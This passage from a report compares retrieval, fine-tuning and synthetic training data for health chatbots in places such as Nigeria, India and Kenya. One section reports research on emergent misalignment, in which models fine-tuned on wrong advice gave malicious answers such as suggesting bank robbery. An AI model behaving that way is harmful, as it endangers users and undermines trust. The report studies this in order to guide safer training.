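The corpora differed just as much. Retrieval did best where a passage contained the answer, as in the news and surgical tests, and barely helped where the corpus held only related medical text. Patel and colleagues found a similar pattern across separate studies. In one, giving GPT-4o a European heart guideline raised its accuracy on questions about that guideline from 71.1% to 92.1%. Fine-tuning did best on narrow tasks with clear labels. One group fine-tuned GPT-3, an old model, on 350 visits to rural clinics, and it suggested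 correct diagnoses for children about as often as paediatricians did (87.3% against 91.3%, not a significant difference). These studies used different tasks, so they don't show how well retrieval would have diagnosed the children or how well fine-tuning would have worked on the heart guideline questions.

How much the model had already learned about the subject also affected the results. Gemini could already give most of the surgical advice before anyone adapted it, so fine-tuning on a few hundred answers was enough to match retrieval. The news questions were the only test designed around facts that could not have been in the models' training data. Retrieval won that test by more than 35 points, although the fine-tuning there used raw text. A clinic whose protocol follows common practice is closer to the surgical study. If its protocol contains unusual thresholds or recent changes, it is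 closer to the news test and has a stronger reason to start with retrieval.

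## Can guidelines be turned into training data?

A clinic with guidelines but few labelled examples can ask a language model to write examples from the guidelines. In several experiments, small models trained on such synthetic data answered questions about a set of documents roughly as well as the same models did with retrieval before this training. But the most successful methods needed hundreds of times as much text as the documents contained, and few of the tests were medical. HelpMum, a health organisation in Nigeria, trained two chatbots mostly on machine-written material, and one became less safe than the model it started from.

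### From a guideline sentence to training examples

As in retrieval, a program first splits each guideline into passages. A language model, usually stronger than the one the team wants to train, then writes questions and answers about each passage, along with restatements of it. A filter removes the bad ones, and the team trains its own model on the rest. In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss covers only the answer, but a restatement has no question, so the model learns to predict the whole restatement.

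The following invented examples show what a model might write from the WHO rule on magnesium sulfate, which sets criteria for breathing rate, knee reflexes and urine output.

| Form | Generated text |
|---|---|
| Question and answer | At what breathing rate should staff withhold magnesium sulfate? Below 16 breaths a minute. |
| Patient case | A woman's next dose of magnesium sulfate is due. Her reflexes and urine output are normal, but she is breathing 14 times a minute. The midwife withholds the dose. |
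| Teacher's explanation | Too much magnesium sulfate slows breathing, so count her breaths before you inject. If you count fewer than 16 in a minute, wait. |
| Implication | If she takes 16 breaths a minute or more, the next dose is safe. |

The first three are correct. The implication is dangerous, because a woman who breathes normally should still miss her dose if her knee reflexes are absent. A simple filter that rejects any text containing a number missing from the passage would keep this text, because its only number, 16, is in the passage. It would also reject the correct patient case, because 14 is not. A person or another model has to compare the text with all three criteria to catch the error.

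In early trials for *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy fell when the examples did not name their source document. Naming the source matters even more when guidelines disagree, as the WHO and the Australian society do on breathing rate. Han and colleagues also had the generating model add a short explanation to each answer, because training on bare answers worked poorly.

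### Why a model needs many versions of a fact

A model trained on only one wording of a rule can lower its loss by memorising the sentence. It may then repeat the rule when asked but fail to apply it, like the model that learned the new age for RSV vaccination but used the old one for a patient. Restatements vary the wording and word order but keep the threshold the same. Memorising one version therefore does little to lower the loss on the others, whereas a weight change that links magnesium sulfate, slow breathing and the threshold of 16 breaths per minute lowers it on all of them.

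In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how many versions this takes. They had Qwen2.5-7B repeatedly rewrite 200 short Wikipedia passages, about 30,000 tokens in total, using seven fixed instructions. The instructions asked for key concepts, a mind map, implications, probing questions with answers, case studies, a discussion between two readers, and a teacher's explanation. They then trained the same model on the output and asked it 974 questions without showing it the passages.

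Before training, the model answered 31.3% of questions correctly. Training on five generated texts per passage, the number an earlier method used, raised accuracy to 58.2%, and 27 per passage raised it to 70.7%. With up to 3,200 per passage, or 120 million tokens, accuracy reached 91.3%. The untrained model scored 91.4% when given the passages, so training worked almost as well as supplying the text.

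The result depended on how the text was generated as well as how much of it there was. With the same number of tokens (120 million), plain rephrasing reached 86.9%, and an earlier method that produced much more repetitive text reached only 74.2%. In a smaller run, using any one of the seven instructions alone scored two to nine points lower than using all seven together.

A model that generates training data from only a few expert answers tends to repeat them. In *Retrieval-Augmented Data Augmentation for Low-Resource Domain Tasks*, Seo, Baek and colleagues (2024) started with 10, 30 or 100 labelled examples, including a set of questions about covid-19, and also gave the generator similar examples from other datasets. The resulting data was more varied and trained better models. A clinic with thirty expert answers and a long guideline should probably generate its training data from the guideline,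 since each passage gives the model different material.

### Training that matches retrieval

Han and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on text generated from 265 long documents, mostly fiction, from a reading test called QuALITY. With each of four existing ways of generating data, performance levelled off below that of retrieval as the researchers added more text. Their own method mixed equal parts of question-and-answer pairs and rewritten documents. They also had the generator focus each rewritten document on a particular question, which made the documents cover more topics.

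After training on 700 million generated tokens, about 440 times the length of the source texts, the model answered 68.2% of the questions correctly without any retrieved passages. The original model scored 65.3% with retrieval. Han and colleagues report this difference of 2.9 percentage points as a 4.4% relative gain.

The researchers think the rewritten documents mainly teach facts, while the question-and-answer pairs also teach the model how to recall and use them. In support of this, mixing pairs about clinical documents with rewritten stories improved a model's answers about the stories. The pairs also make the comparison with retrieval a little unfair, because the trained model had practised on explanations written by a model with 70 billion weights, while the model using retrieval had no such practice.

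One of Han and colleagues' three tests was LongHealth, a set of 400 multiple-choice questions about long clinical documents. Llama scored 71.2% after training and 70.0% with retrieval, and Qwen3 8B scored 76.7% and 73.7%. When the trained models were also given retrieved passages, Llama's score rose to 80.3% and Qwen's to 82.3%. This is encouraging for a team that plans to combine the methods, but the test asks about documents the model has studied, while a midwife needs the chatbot to apply a rule to a patient who isn't in any of them.

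Smaller models needed more generated text to match retrieval. Han and colleagues fitted curves to the story results and estimate that an eight-billion-weight model needs 142 times the length of the originals, while a 1.7-billion-weight model, which is closer to the size that fits on a phone, needs 813 times. The 360 pages of guidance in the surgical study come to roughly 240,000 tokens, so at the same ratios a team would have to generate about 34 million tokens for the larger model and 195 million for the smaller one.

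Tang and colleagues' seven instructions beat the best rival method by 0.8 to 3.9 points on their three tests, none of which was medical. The experiments used models with seven or eight billion weights and 15 to 455 million generated tokens. The researchers present the method as a complement to retrieval and a baseline for others to beat.

### Using much less generated text

Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*, short for Decoupled Knowledge Learning, got useful results from far less data. Developers usually build a chat model in two stages, first training it to predict huge amounts of text and then teaching it to follow instructions. Further training on raw documents can damage that second skill. Bhushan and colleagues therefore trained the earlier, text-only version on the documents and added the resulting weight changes to the finished chat model:

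$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{chat}} + \alpha\,\Delta\theta_{\text{documents}}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{chat}}$ is the chat model's weights, $\Delta\theta_{\text{documents}}$ is the change learned from the documents, and $\alpha$, a number up to 1, sets how much of that change to add. The training data was the documents plus generated question-and-answer pairs with half as many words.

They tested Mistral-7B on two non-medical collections, an IBM technical manual and ten general articles. On questions about the manual for which the search had missed the right passage, the original chat model was correct 54.2% of the time and the adapted one 79.3%. A model that has learned the manual can still answer from its weights when retrieval fails. The gain was much smaller on the general articles, where accuracy after a failed search rose from 14.7% to 21.8%. The method also scored lower than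 another method on the IBM manual when the researchers used Llama-3.1-8B with retrieval (80.2% against 82.8%). It works only if the developer has released the text-only version of the model, and a team has to find a good value of $\alpha$ by testing.

In the same experiments, two rival methods that relied on generated questions made Mistral worse at using retrieval on the general articles. Its accuracy fell from 50.4% to 43.2% with one and 38.8% with the other. Bhushan and colleagues traced this to uneven coverage in the questions. For an article that discussed a short-term and a long-term risk of AI, the generator wrote three questions about the short-term risk and one about the long-term risk. Models trained on such data often gave the short-term risk when asked about the long-term one, even when the right passage was in the prompt. A model trained on ten questions about breathing rate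 for every one about urine output could make the same kind of mistake with the magnesium sulfate rule.

When the generated pairs came only from the manual's first three chapters, accuracy on the next two also improved by 2.7 points without retrieval and 5.3 points with it. A team could therefore generate and check pairs for part of a guideline and still get some benefit on the rest, provided it also trains on the full text.

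### Learning to answer as if the document were there

Self-distillation, which Kaplan and colleagues used to protect old facts, can also teach new ones. Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, ran two copies of one model. The teacher copy received a passage, a question and a generated answer, and the student copy received the same question and answer without the passage. The training program then adjusted the student until its next-token probabilities resembled the teacher's:

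$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{v} P_T(v \mid c,q,a_{<i})\,\log\frac{P_T(v \mid c,q,a_{<i})}{P_S(v \mid q,a_{<i})}$$

$P_T$ and $P_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities, $c$ is the passage, $q$ is the question, $a_{<i}$ is the answer so far, and $v$ runs over every possible next token. $N$ is the number of tokens in the answer.

Suppose the answer so far ends in "fewer than". With the WHO passage in its prompt, the teacher gives "16" a probability of 0.90, "12" 0.05 and everything else 0.05. Without the passage, the student gives them 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30, so this position adds 1.76 to the sum. If training moves the student to 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, the position adds only 0.04. At a word such as "breathing", where the passage makes no difference, the two copies' probabilities already match and the weights barely change. Ordinary fine-tuning would push the student towards one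 exact word at every position, which wastes training on phrasing and changes more of what the model has already learned.

Kujanpää and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on four collections of about 200 documents each: Amazon reviews, Wikipedia articles, newspaper articles and Reddit posts. They generated 30 training questions for every test question, or 30,000 per collection. Averaged over the four collections, their model answered 88.4% of the test questions correctly without being given any passages. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions reached 80.7%, and the original model with retrieval reached 89.2%.

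Self-distillation also caused less forgetting. The average score on a general exam fell from 38.3% to 34.0% after self-distillation and to 31.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. When half of each batch came from general instructions, the score was 37.2%. A much larger teacher made the results worse on three of the four collections, so a team may not need a stronger model. The team needs access to the model's full probabilities, however, and if the teacher misinterprets a passage, the student learns the mistake. Kujanpää and colleagues did not test the method in medicine.

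Across these methods, retrieval remained useful after training:

| Method, model and documents | Trained model, no passages | Original model with retrieval | Trained model with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mixed Training, Llama 8B, stories | 68.2% | 65.3% | 69.7% |
| Synthetic Mixed Training, Llama 8B, clinical documents | 71.2% | 70.0% | 80.3% |
| Synthetic Mixed Training, Qwen 8B, clinical documents | 76.7% | 73.7% | 82.3% |
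| Synthetic Mixed Training, Qwen 8B, financial documents | 55.5% | 58.8% | 60.2% |
| DKL, Mistral 7B, IBM manual | 73.8% | 71.8% | 86.6% |
| DKL, Mistral 7B, general articles | 25.8% | 50.4% | 54.6% |
| Self-distillation, Llama 8B, average of four collections | 88.4% | 89.2% | 90.0% |

The trained model with retrieval did best in every row. In Ovadia and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, training on articles usually made retrieval less effective. However, all the test questions here were about documents in the training data, so the table doesn't show how the models perform on questions that the documents don't answer.

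### HelpMum's two models

HelpMum runs WhatsApp chatbots about pregnancy and vaccination. Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026), who work there, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B separately for each subject, using the same LoRA settings and training for three epochs each time.

The maternal model was trained on over 36,000 question-and-answer pairs. About 32% came from a week-by-week pregnancy guide compiled by a Nigerian doctor. The rest came from HelpMum's chatbot logs and from pairs that GPT-4o wrote from web pages by the WHO, UNICEF and African health sites. The vaccination model was trained on over 9,000 pairs, and GPT-4o wrote about 89% of them in the same way. The remainder came from the logs of another AI chatbot, so people probably wrote almost none of the vaccination answers. Ajibade and colleagues describe removing duplicates and tidying the text, but they don't describe any medical check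 of GPT-4o's answers.

Two Nigerian doctors rated the answers to 100 questions on each subject without knowing which model had written them. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five criteria and flagged critical issues, meaning medical errors, safety concerns and advice unsuited to the setting.

| Measure | Maternal, original model | Maternal, fine-tuned | Vaccination, original model | Vaccination, fine-tuned |
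|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy | 4.17 | 4.38 | 4.57 | 4.34 |
| Safety | 4.12 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 3.98 |
| Relevance to African settings | 3.95 | 4.10 | 3.99 | 3.79 |
| Overall score | 4.07 | 4.27 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| Critical issues | 14 | 7 | 13 | 38 |

The maternal model's overall score rose by 4.9% and the vaccination model's fell by 5.2%, each a change of about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. The 192% rise in critical issues for vaccination is more worrying. Safety concerns alone went from 3 to 15, and about two-thirds of those were about the cold chain, the system that keeps vaccines at a safe temperature. One doctor noted that the model underestimated time limits for using a mixed vaccine during a power cut.

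The instructions to GPT-4o may have contributed to the errors. For vaccination, they emphasised settings with few resources. If a web page did not explain what to do with vaccines during a power cut, GPT-4o would have had to supply the advice itself. This is only a guess, because the study did not trace the errors to particular training pairs.

Ajibade and colleagues attribute the contrast partly to the clinician-curated material, but their experiment can't isolate its effect. The maternal model had four times as much data and therefore about four times as many weight updates. Its reported training loss was 0.47, against 1.82 for the vaccination model, so the vaccination model may have fitted its data less well. The subjects also differed, and the original model was already better at vaccination, which left less room for improvement. After fine-tuning, the two models scored almost the same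 for medical accuracy, at 4.38 and 4.34. Training may have pulled both towards the quality of similar GPT-4o answers, raising one score and lowering the other.

The two raters were co-authors and worked for HelpMum, although the blinding gives some protection against bias. GPT-4o and another language model wrote the test questions. A cleaner experiment would train two vaccination models on equal numbers of pairs, one set checked by clinicians and the other unchecked. It would also test retrieval, which HelpMum did not try and which could have given the original model the cold-chain guidance directly.

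The doctors liked the fine-tuned vaccination model's answers about as much as the original's (4.16 against 4.14), despite the extra safety problems. A pilot that measured only which answers users or staff preferred would probably have missed them.

### Wrong answers can change more than medical advice

The errors HelpMum found were about vaccines, but training on enough wrong answers can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers.

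The researchers tested the copies on 44 prompts about subjects such as money, politics and health, and counted responses that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers in every field led to such responses, but copies trained on correct answers gave none. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

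Wang and colleagues think the model has learned many kinds of character from its original training text, including reckless and malicious ones. Strengthening such a character lowers the loss by making wrong medical answers easier to predict, but it also brings out the character's other habits. They found a pattern of internal activity associated with toxic characters, and could make GPT-4o misbehave or behave better by strengthening or weakening that pattern.

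A model's safety after fine-tuning depends on the share of wrong answers in its training data. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and subtly wrong health answers, mild misalignment appeared when 25% were wrong. The toxic pattern was already more active at 5%, although behaviour tests found no misalignment at that level. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports a stricter limit for GPT-4o across finance, law, health and code. Fine-tuned versions came close to the original model's safety only when at least 90% of the training answers were correct, and even then they often gave fewer excellent answers than the original.

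A small dataset can still harm a model if most of its examples are bad. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of harmful career advice, and about 45% of its answers to test prompts of the same kind were misaligned. Training on a random 5% of those examples, about 295, gave a slightly higher rate. These models were trained only on bad advice, so the result doesn't show that a good dataset with 5% bad answers would have the same effect.

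Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice. All 12 got worse on a test of unfinished sentences about themes such as harm, deception and power, and seven also became less truthful. Because the test includes human safety, some of the decline may reflect the medical training itself. The decline was greater in larger models. The researchers also cite an earlier study in which medical training produced a misalignment rate of about 42% in Qwen3-32B but 0% to 9% in the 8B version. A clinic can't assume a small model is safe, though, because Paulo and colleagues found the effect in every model they tested, down to about one billion weights.

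By stopping training early, Schreiber and Goldstein could preserve truthfulness in four of six cases while the model kept at least 90% of what it had learned. Early stopping never prevented the broader decline at that level of retention. It is irrelevant for a health team anyway, because the skill the models retained was giving reckless medical advice.

Mixing in ordinary conversation may help more. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on half bad advice and half general chat. Both models showed at most negligible misalignment after training on bad medical advice, but Qwen reached 18% misalignment after risky financial advice. The researchers credit the chat data for the low rates, but the models' small size may also have contributed.

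Most of these experiments used deliberately wrong answers. Accidental errors in machine-written data are less consistent, so they are less likely to make a model generally reckless. Nobody reported testing HelpMum's vaccination model for misbehaviour outside medicine, and its cold-chain errors are not evidence of such misbehaviour.

### Checking machine-written answers

Subtle errors do at least as much damage as obvious ones, so skimming for anything strange is a poor check. The clinician should have the source passage beside each answer and compare every number, condition and exception with it. In the German hospital study, about a quarter of the machine-written pairs failed a physician's check, which would be far too high an error rate for a chatbot's training answers.

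An automatic safety filter can't replace this comparison. When Paulo and colleagues removed the fifth of the bad advice that a standard filter rated most harmful, misalignment hardly changed. The filter is still worth running, because it separated good advice from bad almost perfectly when the data contained both. But "withhold the dose below 12 breaths a minute" reads like careful medical advice and contains no harmful language for a filter to detect.

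Checking every answer is realistic for hundreds of examples, but not for the volumes of training data at which fine-tuning matched retrieval. 34 million tokens is 340,000 texts of 100 tokens each. A clinician checking one text a minute would need about 5,700 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work.

A random sample can show whether errors are common. If 5% of the texts were wrong, a sample of 60 would have less than a 5% chance of containing no errors, so 60 correct texts are reasonable evidence that the true rate is below 5%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 correct texts. But errors in generated data come in clusters, because a generator that gets one passage wrong may repeat the mistake in hundreds of restatements. A random sample could miss all of them. It is safer to check some texts from every passage, and to check every distinct claim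 about doses, thresholds and reasons to withhold treatment.

Wang and colleagues recommend taking the most care over the data used near the end of training. They started with a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Training it on 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misaligned answers. When they trained another copy on a similar number of correct health answers instead, only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned. A team with a few hundred clinician-written answers could therefore save them for the end of training, but they might not correct a wrong threshold learned earlier. The copy trained on health answers behaved well in general but was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

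## What have health organisations with few labels built?

Three field projects that started without a large set of expert answers all left the model's weights unchanged. ASHABot and SMARThealth GPT retrieve guideline passages to answer questions from community health workers in India. The developers of AI Consult, which checks clinicians' decisions in Kenya, put a summary of the relevant guidelines in the prompt instead of retrieving passages, and rely on a strong general model for the rest.

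| System | What the builders had | Users | Method | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASHABot | Government handbooks and a list of common questions | Community health workers | Retrieval with GPT-4 | Supervisors answer questions that the corpus does not cover |
| SMARThealth GPT | Indian pregnancy guidelines and a screening app | Community health workers | Retrieval with GPT-4 | Doctors reviewed questions and answers during development |
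| AI Consult | Electronic records, care protocols and a quality team | Clinical officers | GPT-4o with a designed prompt | The clinician makes every decision |

### ASHABot's handbooks and voice messages

*ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that Microsoft Research and the non-profit Khushi Baby built for Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs) in Rajasthan. Nearly a million ASHAs help Indian families with pregnancy, childcare, vaccination and contraception. Each serves about 1,000 people after three or four weeks of initial training. Their supervisors, auxiliary nurse-midwives with 18 months of training, cover several villages and are often hard to reach.

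The team included doctors and had the government's seven-part training module for ASHAs. It also had a working open-source retrieval chatbot that an earlier project had used with cataract patients. With these resources and no reported stock of checked answers, retrieval was the natural choice.

An ASHA asks a question in Hindi on WhatsApp, which she already uses. She can type it, record it or tap a related question the chatbot suggests. The system transcribes speech, translates the question into English and searches the corpus. GPT-4 then writes an answer from the retrieved passages, and the ASHA can read it or listen to it.

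To find gaps in the corpus, Khushi Baby collected 197 questions that ASHAs often ask. The chatbot could not answer 76 of them, so the team added documents on those topics and tried again. They did not need expert answers to do this. According to Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India’s frontline health workers*, the corpus later contained around 40 documents from the Indian government, UNICEF and other health bodies. Microsoft also refers loosely to fine-tuning the system, but Ramjee and colleagues describe only retrieval and changes to prompts.

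In a pilot, Khushi Baby's field workers asked 374 questions and marked 290 answers as accurate, though 17 of those were incomplete. Nine answers were inaccurate, three of them because government-approved documents disagreed, for instance about a dose. The team fixed these by adding answers that doctors had verified and instructing the model to prioritise recent additions. The other 75 replies were "I don't know", mostly because of transcription and translation errors. In one case, the system translated "ASHA" as "hope", the word's ordinary meaning in Hindi. The team then gave GPT-4 the Hindi question alongside the English one.

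### When the corpus has no answer

ASHABot sends a question it cannot answer to several supervisors. If the ASHA spoke the question, they also receive the recording. GPT-4 combines their replies, following the majority if they disagree. If fewer than three relevant replies arrive, or the vote is tied, ASHABot sends the question to more supervisors. The ASHA then receives the combined answer. Doctors on the team approve any addition to the corpus.

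In a field study with 20 ASHAs and 15 supervisors, this hardly worked. Over 107 days the ASHAs sent 1,612 clinical questions. The chatbot answered 1,348 of them and passed the other 264 to the supervisors, who reached a combined answer for only 19. These answers took 59 hours on average, and by then the ASHAs had usually found the information elsewhere.

The supervisors agreed to answer only about a fifth of the 6,915 requests they received. In interviews, they said they had no incentive to do this extra work and found some questions too basic. Other questions left out essential details, such as whether a dose was for a mother or a newborn, and the system gave supervisors no way to ask for them. Some supervisors were also afraid of having gaps in their knowledge on record. "Everyone will know that I don't know the answer," one said.

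Ramjee and colleagues suggest letting ASHAs rephrase unclear questions before a supervisor sees them, and limiting how many questions each supervisor handles. Neither change would give supervisors more time, so a team that plans to rely on experts for unanswered questions should probably budget for their time from the start.

### Why users' trust is weak evidence of accuracy

The ASHAs liked being able to ask basic or embarrassing questions without a supervisor judging them. Many tested the chatbot on things they already knew, then gradually stopped checking its answers. Its "I don't know" replies increased their trust. If the chatbot and a supervisor disagreed, the ASHAs were more inclined to believe the chatbot, partly because its welcome messages named the state health ministry as a partner. The researchers interviewed only active users, so these views are probably more favourable than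 average.

Before the field study, two doctors graded samples of the chatbot's answers and gave them average accuracy scores of 94% and 85%. At similar accuracy, dozens of the 1,348 answers in the field would have been at least partly wrong. Yet the ASHAs reported only two answers that conflicted with what they knew. Both reports came from the same woman, and the researchers judged the chatbot right both times. People with a few weeks of training can't be expected to catch a chatbot's medical errors, however much they use it.

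Privacy can also let mistakes go unreported. One ASHA told the interviewers that she had mixed up two babies' vaccines in a crowded session and asked ASHABot what to do. It told her she could give the missed vaccines the following month, and she stopped worrying. She might never have admitted the mistake to a supervisor, but a supervisor could have checked on the babies. A chatbot that handles such questions needs instructions to tell users which events they must report.

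ASHABot has grown since the study. Microsoft's undated article gives 869 registered ASHAs, all in one district. According to Khushi Baby's *An integrated public health platform*, 7,800 ASHAs asked 70,000 questions in 2025. They averaged about nine questions each, compared with 88 messages each in the much shorter field study. But questions and messages may have been counted differently, and a field worker regularly phoned the study's participants to help and encourage them. The 2025 figures show that many workers have tried the chatbot, but they don't measure whether it improved patients' care.

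### SMARThealth GPT's question cards

The George Institute for Global Health and the University of Oxford already had an app, SMARThealth Pregnancy, that helps ASHAs screen women for anaemia, high blood pressure and diabetes. A trial in the states of Haryana and Telangana involved 144 ASHAs. The two institutions wanted to add a chatbot that would answer only from Indian guidelines, so they chose retrieval with GPT-4.

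The George Institute's *Building AI Solutions Based on Essential Needs, Not Just Hype (Part 2)* explains how the team decided what the chatbot had to cover. GPT-4 could have generated likely questions from the guidelines, but those would have shown what the documents contained, not what ASHAs needed to know. The researchers instead printed 120 questions on cards and asked groups of ASHAs to sort them into "often asked", "sometimes asked" and "never asked". The discussions produced more questions that the workers found hard to answer, and the team ended up with nearly 200 real ones. (A later post, The George Institute's *AI for Community Health Workers in India*, gives the number of prepared questions as 130.)

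Doctors then checked the questions and helped to write suitable answers. A factsheet from The George Institute (2024) lists a collection of "gold-standard" questions with clinically validated answers as the step after retrieval. These are labelled examples, so the project started with few labels and created some to improve and check a system that could already run. Two hundred would make a useful test set, but Prabha and colleagues used more than twice as many to fine-tune Gemini on surgical advice.

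The first field test showed that a chatbot built for typed questions did not suit ASHAs. One ASHA said that they never typed on their phones and instead dictated text or sent voice messages. In both states, typing a question took much longer than speaking it. The developers added voice input, spoken answers and a feature that rewords unclear questions, using recordings from the field to see how ASHAs phrase things.

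These findings concern usability, and the George Institute's accounts of the field tests include no accuracy figures. In *Transforming Healthcare Education*, Al Ghadban, Lu and colleagues present the system as a case study in building a retrieval pipeline. Ramjee and colleagues describe that work as technical development and benchmarking, not deployment with users. The project cycle ran from 2023 to 2024, with a plan to integrate the chatbot into the pregnancy app. No account of routine use appears to have been published by 2026, so SMARThealth GPT is better evidence about how to collect questions than about how well retrieval works in the field.

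### AI Consult and the prompt-only option

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda had used electronic records since 2017 and later added decision trees for some common conditions. These tools and other quality-improvement work raised adherence to guidelines from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%. But the trees covered few of the problems that a clinical officer sees in a day, while a general language model contains some information about nearly all of them.

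*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the version of AI Consult that Penda introduced in January 2025. Whenever a clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the system sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, yellow is advice the clinician can choose to open, and red is a warning the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. An earlier version ran only when a clinician pressed a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits.

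The prompt contains facts about Penda's clinics, a summary of the relevant Kenyan guidelines, definitions of each category and a few examples of red, yellow and green responses. The system uses neither fine-tuning nor search. The examples are labelled data, but a team needs only a handful, and they take effect immediately. Penda used them to make missing vital signs trigger a red warning. When early versions gave too many warnings about incomplete patient histories, Penda edited the prompt to loosen that threshold. Penda can also switch to a better or cheaper model without retraining.

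This design suits a service whose essential guidance is short enough to include in every prompt. It would work less well for a chatbot that has to find one dose in dozens of manuals. The design also depends on a user who can recognise bad advice. A clinical officer can examine the patient and overrule GPT-4o, while an ASHA who asks about an unfamiliar drug may have nothing to compare the answer with.

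### Fewer errors but no clear effect on patients

Korom and colleagues gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits according to the abstract, but the two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated a sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is five to six fewer visits with a diagnostic error per hundred, and about seven fewer with a treatment error.

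The tool made much less difference in its first month, when treatment errors fell by only 4%, which was not statistically significant. Penda then made the system faster, coached clinicians and showed them how often they left red warnings unresolved. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%. It stayed at about 40% in the other group, where the system recorded warnings but did not display them. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

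Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a separate randomised trial to test whether patients did better when clinical officers used AI Consult. They published the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

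| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | – | – | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | – | – | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |

The difference in treatment failure was not statistically significant. Failure was slightly more common among patients whose clinicians had the tool, but slightly less common after adjustment, probably because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. The estimated effect of the tool ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

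Some benefits would also take longer than 14 days to appear. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her notice a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed the defect. One case can't show how often this happens, but the trial's main outcome might not have included such cases even if they occurred regularly.

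An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. That rate is acceptable when a clinician reads every warning, but much more worrying in a chatbot that advises patients directly. AI Consult shows that a prompt-only system can reduce clinicians' errors, but neither study compared the prompt with retrieval or fine-tuning, so we don't know whether those methods would have done better or worse.

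### How everyday use produces labels

Once a chatbot is in use, it collects the real questions that its builders lacked at the start. A question becomes a labelled example only when a qualified person answers it or judges an answer to it, but even unlabelled questions are useful. *Health-Pariksha* (Gumma, Raghunath and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 models in the same retrieval set-up, using questions that Indian patients had asked a medical chatbot in Indian English and four other Indian languages.

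| What the log contains | First use | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| A question outside the corpus | Find or write the missing document | Test question |
| An expert's answer | Add it to the corpus after a doctor approves it | Training example |
| An expert's correction | Fix the passage or instruction behind the mistake | Training example with the corrected answer |
| A misheard word | Add it to the speech system's dictionary | Test of voice input |

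Extending the corpus first makes sense because a single approved answer can help the next person who asks, while a single training example would have almost no effect on a model. Fine-tuning becomes worth considering when the team has hundreds of examples. The team should reserve some logged questions for testing and keep them out of both the corpus and the training data.

At ASHABot's rate of 19 combined answers in 107 days, an organisation that waited for supervisors to volunteer answers would need nearly seven years to collect the 450 that Prabha and colleagues used for training. A larger user base doesn't solve this. If ASHABot had failed to answer the same share of its 70,000 questions in 2025, it would have passed on about 11,500, far more than its supervisors could handle. An organisation that already pays people to answer questions is in a better position. Before Jacaranda Health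 in Kenya trained a Swahili model, it hired nurses to reply to pregnant women's text messages one by one (NPR, *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?*, 2026).

Logs can also mislead. In the ASHABot study, 59% of messages were taps on questions the chatbot had suggested. Taps are poor evidence of what ASHAs want to know or how they would phrase it, so a team should analyse typed and spoken questions separately from them. The team should also sort unanswered questions by cause before sending any to an expert, since many may be transcription errors.

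Users' approval cannot replace an expert's judgement. ASHAs answered "Yes" to 95.7% of the polls that asked whether an answer was helpful, but they had no reliable way to know whether it was correct. Clinicians' behaviour is also a poor label. In the AI Consult trial, the panel disagreed with 72% of clinicians' decisions about whether to follow a red warning, so a model trained to give only the warnings clinicians followed would also learn some of their mistakes.

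Experts also disagree with each other. When two physicians rated the same Penda visit, they agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error (kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement). Two clinicians should therefore check at least a sample of any training set and discuss the cases on which they differ.

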